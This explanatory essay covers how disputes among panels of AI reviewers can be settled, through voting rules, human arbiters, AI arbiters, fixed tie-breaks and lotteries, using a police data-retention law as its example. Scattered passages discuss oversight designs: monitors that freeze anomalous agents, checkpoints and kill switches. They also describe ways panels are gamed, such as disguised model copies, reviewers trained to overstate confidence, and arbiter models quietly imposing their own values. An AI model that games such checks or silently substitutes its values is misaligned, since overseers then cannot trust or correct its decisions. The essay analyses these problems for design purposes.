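Other voting methods can avoid cycles but have different faults. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more options, no method of combining rankings can do all of the following: accept any set of rankings, always produce a consistent group ranking, follow unanimous preferences, compare two options using only the voters' preferences between those two, and avoid simply copying one voter.

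A related problem arises when reviewers vote on their reasons as well as on the decision. Suppose they all agree that the police should be allowed to keep data longer if and only if old data helps solve crimes and the police can store it securely.

| | Is old data useful? | Is storage secure? | Extend the period? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | Yes | No | No |
| Reviewer B | No | Yes | No |
| Reviewer C | Yes | Yes | Yes |
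| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each reviewer is consistent, but the majority inconsistently accepts both reasons for an extension and rejects the extension. Philosophers call this the *discursive dilemma*, and legal scholars first described it in courts with several judges. The police get longer storage if the panel votes on the reasons and applies the agreed test, but not if it votes only on the conclusion.

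Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that no voting rule can avoid the problem in every case while treating all voters equally and all questions in the same way. A legislature could treat the questions differently by deciding beforehand that votes on the reasons take priority. The panel's decisions would then always match its published reasons, although sometimes, as here, most reviewers would oppose the result. If the legislature doesn't settle the procedure beforehand, someone who knows how the reviewers are leaning can choose the procedure that gives their own preferred outcome.

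### Different knowledge and different values

Reviewers need to differ to catch one another's mistakes, but differences in their values make agreement harder. Three models trained on similar data to follow the same constitution will often agree and often make the same mistakes. If developers train them on different data and with different methods, the models may share fewer errors but also have different values. Those differences in values can widen the gridlock interval under unanimity, while under majority rule they can create cycles and give more influence to whichever reviewer is in the middle.

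One way to reduce this conflict is to separate the factual questions from the value questions. A legislature could set the standard, for example by allowing longer storage if it would help solve at least 200 more burglaries a year and would pass a particular security test. Reviewers with different data and methods could then vote on whether a proposal meets the standard. They would still disagree about borderline cases, and a reviewer whose values conflicted with the standard might distort its factual findings to change the result. The studies of correlated errors did not measure the models' values, so they don't show whether developers can make models' errors more independent without making their values diverge.

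A more independent panel can also be less accurate. Hossain and colleagues found that leading models shared few errors with small open models, with a correlation of only 0.07. A mixed panel of eleven had 3.83 effective votes, compared with 1.41 for GPT, Claude and Grok. But the majority of the mixed panel was right 91.5% of the time, while the majority of the three leading models was right 93.3% of the time, because the small models were much less accurate. On the safety dataset, the mixed panel did better, with 71.3% compared to 68.0%. A designer would have to test both panels on the kind of decision the chosen panel will make.

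### Who gets a vote?

Copies matter much more under majority rule than under unanimity. Suppose C's developer adds two copies of C to the panel under different names. The five ideal points are now 10, 40, 60, 60 and 60, so the stable period rises from 40 days to 60. Under unanimity, the same copies would not widen the gridlock interval, because C already has a veto. The equal treatment of voters that May's theorem requires does not prevent this problem, because someone still has to decide who the voters are.

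Copies can also make a panel look more careful than it is. Li and Hai found that running the same model three times and taking the majority barely reduced losses, because the repeated votes were nearly identical. Voting among copies helped somewhat in *Increasing LLM Response Trustworthiness Using Voting Ensembles* (Nair-Kanneganti, Chan and colleagues, 2025), which tested 50 copies of Llama 3 70B on multiplication problems. Requiring stronger agreement raised the accuracy of the group's answers from 61% to 88%, though the group answered fewer questions.

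Taking a majority vote among copies of a model works when the model's errors are scattered. But on some questions a model tends towards one particular wrong answer, and if it gives that answer more than half the time, adding copies makes the majority more likely to be wrong. If the model has a 60% chance of error on a yes-or-no question, the majority of three independent runs is wrong 65% of the time, and the majority of 101 is wrong about 98% of the time.

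Exact copies are fairly easy to ban, but near-copies are harder to define. Two companies might adapt the same open model, or one might train its model on another's answers. Giving each developer one vote would stop the simplest kind of vote-stuffing, though a company could set up subsidiaries to get more votes. The rule also would not guarantee that the votes were independent. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each of the seven developers, the number of effective votes fell from 2.18 to 1.93.

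Another option is to give votes to groups of models that behave alike. Chetlapalli, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Diverse by Reasoning*, compared how 25 models reasoned about 350 questions and sorted them into clusters. They let the most typical model from each of three clusters vote on forecasting questions. This panel outperformed a vote of all 25 models on both sets of forecasts, with 88% fewer calls to the models. Choosing the most dissimilar models did not consistently help.

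However, systems that reason similarly can have different values. A and C might analyse evidence in the same way while A wants 10 days and C wants 60, so giving them one shared vote would leave one side of the dispute unrepresented. A company could also train a copy of C to write in a different style to place it in another cluster. The copy's votes would be harder to disguise, so the legislature could compare candidates on a large set of secret cases before giving them seats. Some cases should have known answers, to reveal shared mistakes, and others should be disputes about values, to reveal each candidate's ideal point. Whoever wrote the cases and decided how much similarity was too much would strongly influence which reviewer ended up in the middle.

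## Can a human break the tie?

A human can settle disputes between AI systems if the disputes are few enough for someone to think about each one. The case for a human arbiter is strongest when the systems disagree about values or authority. On questions of fact, human arbiters correct many AI mistakes, but they also overrule some systems that are right.

### Why a person should decide

When A and C agree on the facts but not on how much privacy is worth, more expertise won't settle the dispute, so it matters who has the right to decide for everybody else. A minister or a member of parliament can base a claim to that right on an election, while Reviewer B has only the backing of the company that trained it.

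A human arbiter can also be held accountable for the result. Voters can remove a minister, and a court can make an official explain a decision. But this works only if the person actually made the decision. An official who has only a few seconds for each dispute will be blamed for the outcome despite having barely read the case.

Disagreement between the reviewers also helps people decide which proposals to check. Suppose three reviewers each wrongly approve 5% of harmful proposals. If their errors are independent, all three will approve fewer than one in a thousand of the harmful proposals that at least one of them approves. The reviewers disagree on the rest, so a human sees them. If their errors instead have the correlation of 0.56 that Hossain and colleagues found among leading models, all three will approve about a quarter of those proposals, and the human won't see them. An arbiter should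 therefore also check some unanimous approvals.

*BoardroomAI* (2026), a design for panels of AI specialists, is more selective about what it sends to a person. Its moderator asks for human judgement when, for example, firm requirements conflict, a trade-off between values can't be resolved, or a sensitive decision is nearly tied. Only a human can postpone a required value judgement. If the system doesn't get the answers it needs, it abstains or returns the decision marked as unresolved.

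### Two designs from 2026

*From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (Ruan, 2026) describes a system in which a company submits a job and AI agents negotiate how to do it. The agents represent departments such as finance, compliance and engineering, and software enforces the terms they agree on. If they don't agree by a deadline, another AI agent, the "Consensus Mediator", restates the disputed terms and asks for revised bids. If they still can't agree, the dispute goes to a human committee that represents stakeholders, ethicists and legal experts. The committee can issue a binding directive, override particular terms or cancel the job.

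The mediator can't impose a result but can reduce the committee's work. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proposes a similar role, with a mediator who helps AI agents find the source of their disagreement rather than a judge who picks a winner. For the retention law, a mediator might discover that A and C disagree only about how many investigations use old data. Someone could then count the files, and the committee wouldn't have to rule on the value of privacy.

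Ruan and Zhang (2026), in *AgentCity*, divide the work differently. AI agents make the operating rules, ordinary software carries them out, and humans adjudicate. The agents' voting method has its own tie-break, so a tied vote doesn't go to a person. People step in when something seems to have gone wrong:

1. A monitoring program compares an agent's behaviour with its usual pattern, using two independent scorers.
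2. If the behaviour looks abnormal, the software freezes the agent's work and alerts the human adjudicators.
3. An "Override Panel" of at least five people, and preferably seven, examines the record.
4. The panel can lift the freeze, penalise the agent's human owner or amend the system's constitution.

The freeze doesn't depend on the panel, so suspect work stops even if the humans do nothing. Like other rules that default to inaction, it lets a rival who can trigger the alarm stop work that should continue.

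The two groups of humans would have different powers over the retention law. Ruan's committee could set the period at 45 days. The Override Panel could stop a suspicious search of the data, but it couldn't write an ordinary rule, so it would have to amend the constitution to change the period.

Both are designs, and nobody has tested either as an institution. Ruan illustrates his with an imagined cross-border financial settlement. Ruan and Zhang plan an experiment with 200 agents but have not yet chosen the main model. They will simulate the human adjudicators, so the experiment could show whether the software works as intended, but not whether a real panel would decide wisely or on time.

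### How many disputes would reach the human?

The legislature rarely changes the retention period, so one committee could handle disputes over it. But suppose four AI reviewers also check every request to search the phone data. Each approves 90% of requests, independently of the others, and every split goes to a human. All four approve 65.61% of requests (0.9⁴) and all four reject 0.01% (0.1⁴), which leaves 34.38% in dispute. At 100,000 requests a day, a human would have to decide about 34,000.

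| What goes to a human | Share of requests | Requests a day | Staff needed at five minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every split | 34.4% | 34,380 | 358 |
| Only 2–2 ties, with a majority deciding the rest | 4.9% | 4,860 | 51 |
| All ties, plus a random 5% of 3–1 splits | 6.3% | 6,336 | 66 |

The staff numbers are based on eight hours of uninterrupted work a day. If each dispute got only 30 seconds, 36 people could handle them all, but each person would have to decide about 955 a day.

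Majority rule removes 86% of the human's work, but it approves 29,160 requests a day over one reviewer's objection. People can check a sample of these approvals to estimate how often the objection was right. If they check about 1,460 and find that 2% were mistakes, the true rate is probably between 1.3% and 2.7%, or roughly 380 to 790 wrongly approved requests a day. If that is too many, the legislature can send more of the 3–1 splits to a human.

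The load also depends on how many reviewers there are and how independent they are. With ten independent reviewers, the panel would split on 65% of requests. Real reviewers would agree more often than independent ones, because some requests are plainly improper. If four reviewers all reject the same 8% of requests and each approves about 98% of the rest, each still approves 90% overall, but only about 7,700 requests a day go to a human.

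*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accepts that people can't approve every action in a long chain. It recommends placing human checkpoints according to an action's risk, sensitivity and reversibility, and reviewing other actions in batches. For example, an agent could run an ordinary search and have it checked in a weekly review, but it would need a person's approval before deleting evidence. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that kill switches and rollbacks may not work on agents that act at superhuman speed. It adds that oversight can be burdensome enough to undermine the main reason for using agents, their ability to work on their own.

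### What happens when doctors arbitrate

Breast screening provides some of the best evidence on human arbiters, because follow-up eventually shows who was right. In the British programme, two readers examine each mammogram (an X-ray of the breast) and decide whether to recall the woman for more tests. At some centres, arbiters review only the cases where the readers disagree. At others, they review every case that either reader wants to recall.

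In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) took the records of 50,000 women from two London centres and replaced the second reader with an AI system from Google. Twenty-two readers, working in pairs, arbitrated 8,732 cases, some with an AI second reader and some with the original human one. The records covered 39 months after screening, so the researchers knew which women were later found to have cancer.

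The AI system flagged 3,124 women without cancer for recall, and the arbiters overruled it on 2,307 of them, or 74%. They also overruled it on 93 women whose recall would have been correct. The original screening had found 13 of these cancers, and the other 80 were found later, through symptoms or at the next screening round.

Before arbitration, a human paired with the AI system flagged about a third of the cancers that came to light later, while two humans flagged about one in seven. After arbitration, those figures fell to about 8% and 6%, so the arbiters removed most of the AI system's advantage in finding cancers early.

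The arbiters often had reasons to doubt the system. In 36 of the 84 wrongly overruled cases where the researchers could check, it had correctly recalled the woman but marked the wrong part of the image. The arbiters could also look at older mammograms, which the system didn't use. They saw its boxes around suspicious areas, but no explanation or confidence score. Of the 21 arbiters who answered a survey, 15 said they "somewhat trusted" the system, and only five trusted it more.

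The arbiters prevented about 25 false alarms for each cancer they dismissed. Overall, the AI arrangement was about as accurate as two human readers, but it produced more disputes. At the centre where arbiters saw only disagreements, they would have had to review 9.4% of cases instead of 3.9%. Warren and colleagues still estimate that total reading time there would fall by 36%, because the AI system did half of the initial reading.

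de Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, tested a different arrangement on 10,889 women in Scotland during live screening. Their AI system flagged 1,345 women whom the ordinary process had not recalled. Arbiters agreed to recall 55 of them and found 11 cancers, in addition to the 106 that routine screening had found. They took 30 seconds or less over 63% of the reviews. Some of these quick decisions were good ones, since three of the 11 cancers came from them. But the researchers don't yet have the three years of follow-up that would show how many cancers the arbiters dismissed.

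People may also treat an AI system's opinion differently from a colleague's. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) had four radiologists review first readings by either an AI system or another radiologist. The odds that they corrected a wrong first reading were about twice as high when it came from the AI system. Telling them the source of the first reading raised the share of cases in which they corrected an error from 13.6% to 19.1%. They also dismissed 13 correct findings by the AI system.

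Too much deference was therefore not the main problem in these studies. But the arbiters were specialists who could examine the same image as the AI system. An official reading technical arguments from systems that know far more than he does might defer much more often.

### Judging between two arguing AIs

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, put people in a position closer to that official's. In their experiments, 507 people answered questions about ten scientific and technological developments that few of them would know well. Each person chose between two statements, one true and one false. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then argued for opposite sides, each taking three turns of at most 100 words, and the person chose again.

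Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. It started below 50% because the researchers had arranged for about half of the participants to begin with a false belief about the general topic. When a single AI adviser argued for one answer, which could be the wrong one, accuracy did not improve (51.3% before and 48.8% after). With several judges and a weighted vote, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found that debate had a similar advantage over a single adviser when people judged claims about COVID-19. Fewer people abandoned a correct belief with debate. People who already held mainstream scientific views benefited most, though debate also made sceptics less overconfident.

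An arbiter should therefore hear from both A and C rather than rely on a summary written by one of them. Even after hearing both sides, individual judges in Carro and colleagues' debates were wrong 42% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Experts with more time might do better. These experiments also used questions with known answers, so they don't show whether debate helps people decide how much privacy is worth.

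### The dispute of November 2026

If an AI system would often decide better than a human arbiter, people may ask why the human should have the last word. AI company leaders argued publicly about this in November 2026. Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, an Axios article, that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand authority to superintelligent AI systems, and in many cases should. She also quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who said in a February interview that where lives or safety are at stake, "we really want to turn it over" to AI.

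Supporters of this view compare it to self-driving cars. They argue that people should drive much less once the statistics show that the cars are safer than human drivers. But Amodei had also said there would be "many cases where we do want to stay in charge", even if people made worse decisions.

Rivals objected to the whole idea. "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI," wrote Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said, "I want people to have the agency over the future." He also called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", according to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026).

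Amodei replied that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that gains in efficiency or security never justify giving up "legitimacy or self-determination". According to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, he opposes letting AI govern but often favours letting it complete a task such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He accused his rivals of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning", because they repeated slogans about human control without building anything different. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that he did not address his earlier remarks. Axios stood by its report.

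Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, had already called the expectation of a handover the "silent consensus". "It is consensus because people share the intuition that it is inevitable," he said in a lecture that The Harvard Crimson covered in *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). He urged his audience to reject this consensus, and later published the lecture as an essay, *The Silent Consensus* (2026), stating that the views were his own.

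In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz (2026) doubts that any of the companies can keep control in the way they promise. He argues that they know a handover is unpopular but have nothing better to offer: "The Plan is No Plan." He considers every alternative worse, except not building superintelligent AI. A few days before he wrote this, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had suggested a partial answer. They proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how capable their systems become, with safeguards in place before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

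Amodei, Altman and Wang all say publicly that they want people to keep governing, but they don't say which decisions count as governing. Setting the retention period clearly counts, so by Amodei's distinction a human should settle that dispute. The 34,000 disputed searches are harder to classify because each one looks like a task, but together they determine how closely the police watch the population.

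The comparison with self-driving cars also works better for disputes about facts than for disputes about values. Crashes can be counted, and follow-up shows which women had cancer, so people can learn when an AI system should have the last word. No follow-up would show whether A or C was right about the value of privacy, so a better record on factual questions would be a weak reason to let an AI system settle that dispute.

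### Which human?

A president can decide quickly and has a mandate from voters. Speed would help in the bombing case, where the police had only hours before a computer deleted the records. But the AI reviewers may be there partly to restrain the president. If the dispute is about whether to obey a presidential order, the president would be judging his own case.

An official such as a privacy commissioner would know the subject better and, with a trained staff, could handle more cases. But nobody elected the commissioner, and a minister who can dismiss the commissioner may be able to influence the decision.

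A panel makes it less likely that one person's error or bias decides the case, but it takes more work. De Vries and colleagues estimated that their main AI arrangement would save 31% of human readings with one arbiter per case, 25% with two and 19% with three. A panel can also split evenly, so it needs an odd number of members or its own tie-break.

A court hears both sides and publishes its reasons, so it is well suited to deciding whether a minister may override parliament. But judges usually decide whether a rule is lawful, not whether 40 days would be better than 50. A full hearing would also take far too long for thousands of searches a day.

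The choice of arbiter can therefore change the result. In the same deadlock, a president who campaigned on crime might choose 60 days, while a privacy commissioner might choose 20. A court might leave the period at 30 because the law requires all three reviewers to approve a change. A legislature could send disputes about authority to a court and disputes about facts to an expert panel, and keep disputes about values for itself. But someone would still have to classify each dispute, and A and C might disagree about that too.

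## Can another AI, a fixed rule or a lottery break the tie?

Another AI system can break a tie in seconds, and on questions with checkable answers it may do slightly better than a majority vote. On questions of value it has to add its own judgement, which it often doesn't disclose. Fixed rules and lotteries don't need such a judgement, but a fixed rule always favours somebody and a lottery can produce an extreme result.

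### An AI that judges the others

*AI Research Preference Models* (Foster, Al Omari and colleagues, 2026) compared an AI arbiter with a majority vote. An AI research agent can write many more programs than it can run, so it helps to predict which ones are worth running. In the test, the models predicted which program in each of 1,000 pairs would eventually lead to the better score.

| Method | Correct predictions |
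|---|---|
| Guessing | 50% |
| GPT-5 | 64.66% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.40% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 67.44% |
| Majority vote of the three | 68.04% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 as final arbiter | 69.35% |

The arbiter saw the original task and the three models' reasoning, with their names removed. Its instructions were to weigh the arguments and not to defer to the majority.

The arbiter's lead over the majority vote was only 1.3 percentage points, which could be chance. Claude also sat on the panel, so some of the gain may have come from looking at each problem a second time. New evidence helped far more than arbitration did. GPT-5 was 78.5% accurate when it could spend five minutes on small trial experiments before choosing, and 84.0% accurate when it had four hours. In a factual dispute, gathering evidence is therefore probably better than appointing an arbiter.

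Some systems bring in an arbiter only when a vote is tied. In *Tree of Agents* (2025), several agents each read part of a long document and vote on a multiple-choice question about it. If they tie, a "final decision maker" gets the document and the question.

Some commercial products also have one model chair the others. Perplexity's Model Council, launched in February 2026, sends each question to three models, and a fourth "chair" model combines their responses into one answer, according to Thomson Reuters. *Perplexity Launches Model Council to Cross Validate AI Answers Across Top Models* explains that the answer shows where the models agreed and disagreed. The user can therefore still judge the dispute, but a chair that had to set the retention period would have to choose one number.

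Putting a model in charge doesn't reliably fix a bad discussion. In the debates studied in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, a moderator model picked the final answer if the agents had not agreed by the last round. Moderator or hierarchy failures appeared in 42.9% of the 3,211 failed debates, but that broad category includes groups that kept changing direction. In 219 of the failed debates, the final step produced a wrong answer even though the agents' messages pointed to a better one. Groups with a supervisor that asked questions and gave guidance throughout switched back and forth between answers less often, but they did not fail less often overall.

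### Why an arbiter model adds its own values

Suppose the legislature appoints a fourth AI system, G, and tells it to give due weight to privacy and public safety. The instruction doesn't specify the weights, so they depend on G's own value profile, which comes from its training. If G must choose between A's 10 days and C's 60, it will choose 10 if its ideal point is 34 days and 60 if its ideal point is 36, so a two-day difference in G's ideal point changes the law by 50 days.

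Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, measured how often models pick a winner when their instructions don't determine one. They compared pairs of short answers on five criteria, including correctness, completeness and concision. In 200 of the pairs, each answer was better on at least one criterion, and the instructions did not specify which criteria mattered more. GPT-6.1-sol judged each of these pairs twice, once with the answers in each order. It picked a winner in 176 of the 400 judgments, and in 119 of those it did not state the assumption that made that answer the winner.

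The researchers then told the arbiter to name a winner only if one answer was better on at least one criterion and worse on none. It named no winner in any of the 400 cases. An explicit rule like this can therefore stop an arbiter from quietly adding values, but it does so by leaving the conflict unresolved.

The arbiter's judgement can still affect the result through the scores. In another test, Pan and colleagues used responses that four people had scored the same way, with each response better on some criterion. Under the strict rule, GPT-6.1-sol named a winner in 16 of 45 cases. It had followed the rule every time, but in those 16 cases its own scores showed no conflict. Similarly, G could obey an order not to trade privacy against crime and still side with C by finding that 60 days of storage does not reduce privacy.

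A related experiment gave a single model two conflicting instructions of equal authority. Lee, Kum and colleagues (2026), in *Silent Arbitration*, told models to be two opposed characters at once, such as a buyer and a seller, or a very helpful assistant and a very cautious one. The prompt did not say which should prevail. The models then answered ordinary requests, with these results:

| What the model did | Share of responses |
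|---|---|
| Sided with one character | 45% |
| Blended the two into a compromise | 30% |
| Gave each character's view separately | 23% |
| Refused, or asked which to follow | 2% |

When the researchers asked directly whether the two characters were compatible, the models raised a conflict in 96% of their answers, but they raised one in only half of their answers while carrying out requests. Of the compromises, 35% leaned towards one character, and for the buyer and seller, 62% leaned towards the buyer. An arbiter that had to serve A and C equally could similarly present 50 days as a compromise, although the midpoint between their positions is 35.

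Lee and colleagues tested only five small or medium-sized models, such as GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 8B, and used another AI model to classify the responses. When they repeated the classification with a different model, the shares in the table barely changed, but the share of compromises that leaned to one side rose from 35% to 54%, so the exact size of the hidden lean is uncertain.

The legislature could set the priorities itself and have the arbiter only apply them. This does not always work when the arbiter is a language model that receives the priorities as an instruction. In *Position, Role or Label?* (2026), models chose between two options with numbered priorities, under a rule that the lower number wins. They followed the rule between 51% and 99% of the time, depending on the model and whether its reasoning mode was on, whereas ordinary software would follow it every time.

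### Fixed rules

Designers of working model panels have settled ties in several ways:

- *Order.* *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) takes whichever of the tied answers appears first in the list.
- *Alphabet.* *Wisdom of the AI Crowd (AI-CROWD) for Ground Truth Approximation* (2026), which uses eleven models to label texts, takes the label that comes first alphabetically.
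- *Confidence.* *Unified Multi-Task Relevance Modeling for E-Commerce* (2026) falls back on the models' confidence when all three disagree.
- *Past performance.* *LLM-supported document separation for printed reviews from zbMATH Open* (2026) uses the answer of the model that did best in earlier testing. *DACE For Railway Acronym Disambiguation* (2025) first adds another model to break a tie, and falls back on the historically most accurate model if the answers are too scattered.

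Each of these rules would favour someone in the retention dispute. If the three reviewers each vote for their own ideal period, an alphabetical rule picks A's 10 days, because a computer sorts the text "10" before "40" and "60". If the vote is between "approve" and "reject", the same rule always picks "approve". A rule based on order favours the fastest reviewer or whoever arranges the list.

A rule that sides with the more confident reviewer favours one that overstates its certainty. In the debates that *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* analysed, agents reported an average confidence of 89% in groups that ended up wrong, compared with 93% in groups that ended up right. Confidence also rose more during the debate in the groups that ended up wrong (by 10.5 points) than in those that ended up right (by 5.5). A developer that knew about the rule could also train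 its reviewer to report 100% every time.

Past performance is a better guide, at least for factual questions, but someone has to choose the test. Giving priority to the largest model is cruder still, and would favour the developer with the most computing power. In the zbMATH project, it would have settled ties in favour of a model with 10 billion parameters, although one with 7 billion had done better in testing.

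How much the rule matters depends on how often ties occur. They made up only 0.44% of cases in the text-labelling project. Kohli's nine judges tied on at most 1.1% of items in any dataset, and a scrambling function settled those ties without favouring any judge. But with only two voters, every disagreement is a tie. When Chetlapalli and colleagues tried a panel of two models on 100 forecasting questions, the tie-break decided 72 of them. The choice of tie-break changed the panel's score by up to 0.209 on a 0-to-1 scale, more than any difference between the forecasting methods they compared. No fixed tie-break they tried did better than choosing at random.

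Sometimes a panel has a tie-breaking rule that nobody chose. Kohli found 28 items in his datasets where the most popular human labels were tied, and the software had picked whichever label it stored first. Pan and colleagues found something similar in four small models. When the criteria split evenly between two answers, the models usually made no choice, but whenever they did choose, they picked the answer displayed first. A designer should test what a panel does in a tie, even if its rules don't cover ties.

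### A logic solver as tie-breaker

A fixed procedure can do better than an arbitrary rule if it checks the answer. *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (Akinfaderin and Diallo, 2026) describes such a procedure for syllogisms, which are short arguments with two premises and a conclusion. A syllogism is valid if the conclusion must be true whenever the premises are. Language models make mistakes in judging validity because they tend to accept arguments with believable conclusions and reject arguments with absurd ones.

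Five classifiers, built from three models with different prompts, voted on whether each of 960 syllogisms was valid. If the vote was 5–0 or 4–1, the majority decided. If it was 3–2, a language model translated the syllogism into formal logic, and a program called Z3 tested whether the conclusion followed.

Z3's answer matched the majority's in 46 of these 76 splits and overruled it in 30, correctly in 19 cases and wrongly in 11. The net gain of eight correct answers raised accuracy from 93.4% to 94.3%. This is weak evidence that the overrides were better than chance, since 30 tosses of a fair coin would split at least as unevenly as 19–11 about one time in five.

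In all 11 wrong overrides, Z3 rejected a valid argument because the language model had mistranslated it. For example, the premise "There are no humans that are not made of glass" means that all humans are made of glass. The model translated it as saying that no humans are, and Z3's deductions from that false premise were correct.

The solver worked better as a tie-breaker than as the main judge because of errors like this. On its own, it was right only 74.7% of the time. It recognised nearly all the invalid arguments but only about half of the valid ones, because a mistranslation usually makes a valid argument look invalid and rarely does the reverse. When Akinfaderin and Diallo also let it overrule 4–1 majorities, accuracy fell to 91.7%, below that of the vote alone.

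The method depends on a definition of validity that everyone accepts and a program can test. Parts of the retention dispute meet this condition. A program could check whether a proposal meets a numerical standard. It could also check whether the proposal contradicts an existing law, provided someone translated both correctly. But if the law says that storage must be "proportionate", someone has to define "proportionate" before the solver can use it. A would define it so that 60 days fails, and C would define it so that 60 days passes. The solver could reason rigorously from either definition, but the translator's choice between them would already have decided the result.

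### Drawing lots

The simplest lottery is a *random dictatorship*. Each reviewer names its favourite outcome, and the favourite of one randomly drawn reviewer takes effect. *Lottery Voting* (2010) describes the same idea for elections, where people vote as usual and one randomly drawn ballot decides the result.

The method has an unusual mathematical property. Suppose there are at least three options, and voters may rank them in any order but without ties. Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, showed that only random dictatorships satisfy both of these conditions:

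1. No voter can ever gain by misreporting its preferences.
2. An outcome has no chance of winning if every voter prefers some other outcome.

*The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences* (Brandl, 2015) points out that voters may have unequal chances in the draw, but that only equal chances treat them all alike. Without chance, the only rule that meets both conditions is an ordinary dictatorship, in which the same voter always decides.

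Honesty is safe because a reviewer's answer matters only if the draw selects that reviewer, and in that case naming its true favourite gives it the best result. Other lotteries also make honesty safe but fail the second condition. For example, a computer could draw two periods at random and have the reviewers vote between them. No reviewer gains by lying in a vote between two options, but the computer might draw 200 and 300 days when all three reviewers would prefer 60.

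Gibbard's result matters less when only the number of days is being decided. In that case majority rule selects B's 40 days, and neither A nor C could change that by exaggerating. A lottery's resistance to lying is more useful when the decision also covers warrants and the majority's preferences can form a cycle.

Drawing one reviewer at random to set the retention period gives 10, 40 or 60 days, each with a one-in-three chance. The mean is 36.7 days. The table shows how far the result would be from each reviewer's ideal point.

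| Reviewer | Lottery, on average | Fixed period of 36.7 days | Current 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 26.7 days | 26.7 days | 20 days |
| B | 16.7 days | 3.3 days | 10 days |
| C | 23.3 days | 23.3 days | 30 days |

If each reviewer cares only about how far the period is from its ideal on average, a fixed period of 36.7 days, the average of the three ideals, is as good as the lottery for A and C and much better for B. But with averaging, a reviewer can gain by exaggerating. If C claimed that its ideal was 130 days, the average would be exactly 60, which is C's true ideal. The lottery removes this incentive but makes the result riskier.

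A and B would also rather keep the current 30 days than enter the draw, so a legislature that imposed a lottery would partly be taking C's side. It could instead threaten a lottery to push the reviewers to agree. That could work if large misses are disproportionately bad. If each reviewer's loss is the square of the distance between the chosen period and the one it prefers, all three would prefer any fixed period from 29 to 43 days to the draw.

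The main argument for a lottery is that nobody can bribe, threaten or persuade a fair draw. If each decision goes to one of three reviewers chosen at random, someone who corrupts one reviewer controls only about a third of the decisions, rather than all of them as they would with a single permanent arbiter. A lottery also lets a minority win some of the time instead of losing every vote.

But the corrupted reviewer could name 1,000 days, and the lottery would choose that figure one time in three. Under unanimity, the other two would have blocked it. A lottery is therefore a bad way to decide on anything that could be catastrophic. It can also override a large majority, because if four of five reviewers share a favourite, the fifth still gets its way one time in five. *Strategyproof Randomized Social Choice for Restricted Sets of Utility Functions* (2025) finds that no rule meeting the two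 conditions can do much better than this if voters may be nearly indifferent between their first and second choices.

A draw also settles the disagreement without a reason. If C wins, it can explain why it prefers 60 days, but luck is the only explanation for why its view prevailed over A's. That may be acceptable when both sides have an equal claim, but it would be hard to defend to someone whose movements the police could trace only because C won the draw.

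Repeated attempts are also a problem for a lottery. Suppose the police want to make an improper search that only one of four reviewers would approve. A single draw picks that reviewer 25% of the time, but if the police can submit the request ten times, the chance of drawing that reviewer at least once is 94%. The legislature could bar resubmissions for a fixed period, though someone would have to recognise reworded requests.

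Finally, a fair draw does not help if someone controls the entries. If C's developer adds two copies of C, the chance of 60 days rises from one in three to three in five, and the mean rises to 46 days. Screening out extreme proposals can also decide the result before the draw. Suppose the legislature admits only periods that at least two reviewers prefer to the current 30 days. Only A prefers 10 days to 30, and only C prefers 60 days to 30, so B's 40 days is the only entry left.

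## Does the arbiter become the new concentrated power?

An arbiter can end up with more power than any of the systems whose disputes it settles. The reviewers' vetoes stop any one of them from changing the law alone, but they also stop the group from undoing an arbiter's ruling. The arbiter has the most power when the reviewers' views are far apart and they often split evenly. It has less when other people have to carry out its rulings and can refuse.

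### Rulings that the reviewers cannot undo

Suppose the legislature lets an arbiter set the retention period, and the ruling stands unless all three reviewers agree on a replacement. The arbiter chooses 60 days, double the old 30-day period that no reviewer could change. A and B would like to shorten it, but C vetoes any cut. The arbiter could have chosen any other period in the gridlock interval, from 10 to 60 days, and the reviewers would not have overturned that either.

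*What Determines the Judicial Discretion of the European Court of Human Rights?* (Tsebelis, 2022) applies this reasoning to courts. A court can choose any reading of a law within the range where lawmakers block one another from overruling it. It can later switch to another reading in that range, and they can't reverse that either. The US Supreme Court recognised a constitutional right to abortion in 1973 and withdrew it in 2022. Neither side ever had enough support to overrule the court by amending the constitution.

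An arbiter whose favourite period is outside the range has to accept one it likes less. If its favourite is 100 days, it should choose 60, because all three reviewers would prefer many shorter periods to 100. If A made the only offer, they might replace 100 with just over 20.

The size of the safe range depends on who the reviewers are and how many of them it takes to override the arbiter:

| Reviewers (ideal points in days) | Approvals needed to override | Periods the arbiter can safely choose |
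|---|---|---|
| A, B, C (10, 40, 60) | 3 of 3 | 10 to 60 days |
| A, B, C (10, 40, 60) | 2 of 3 | 40 days only |
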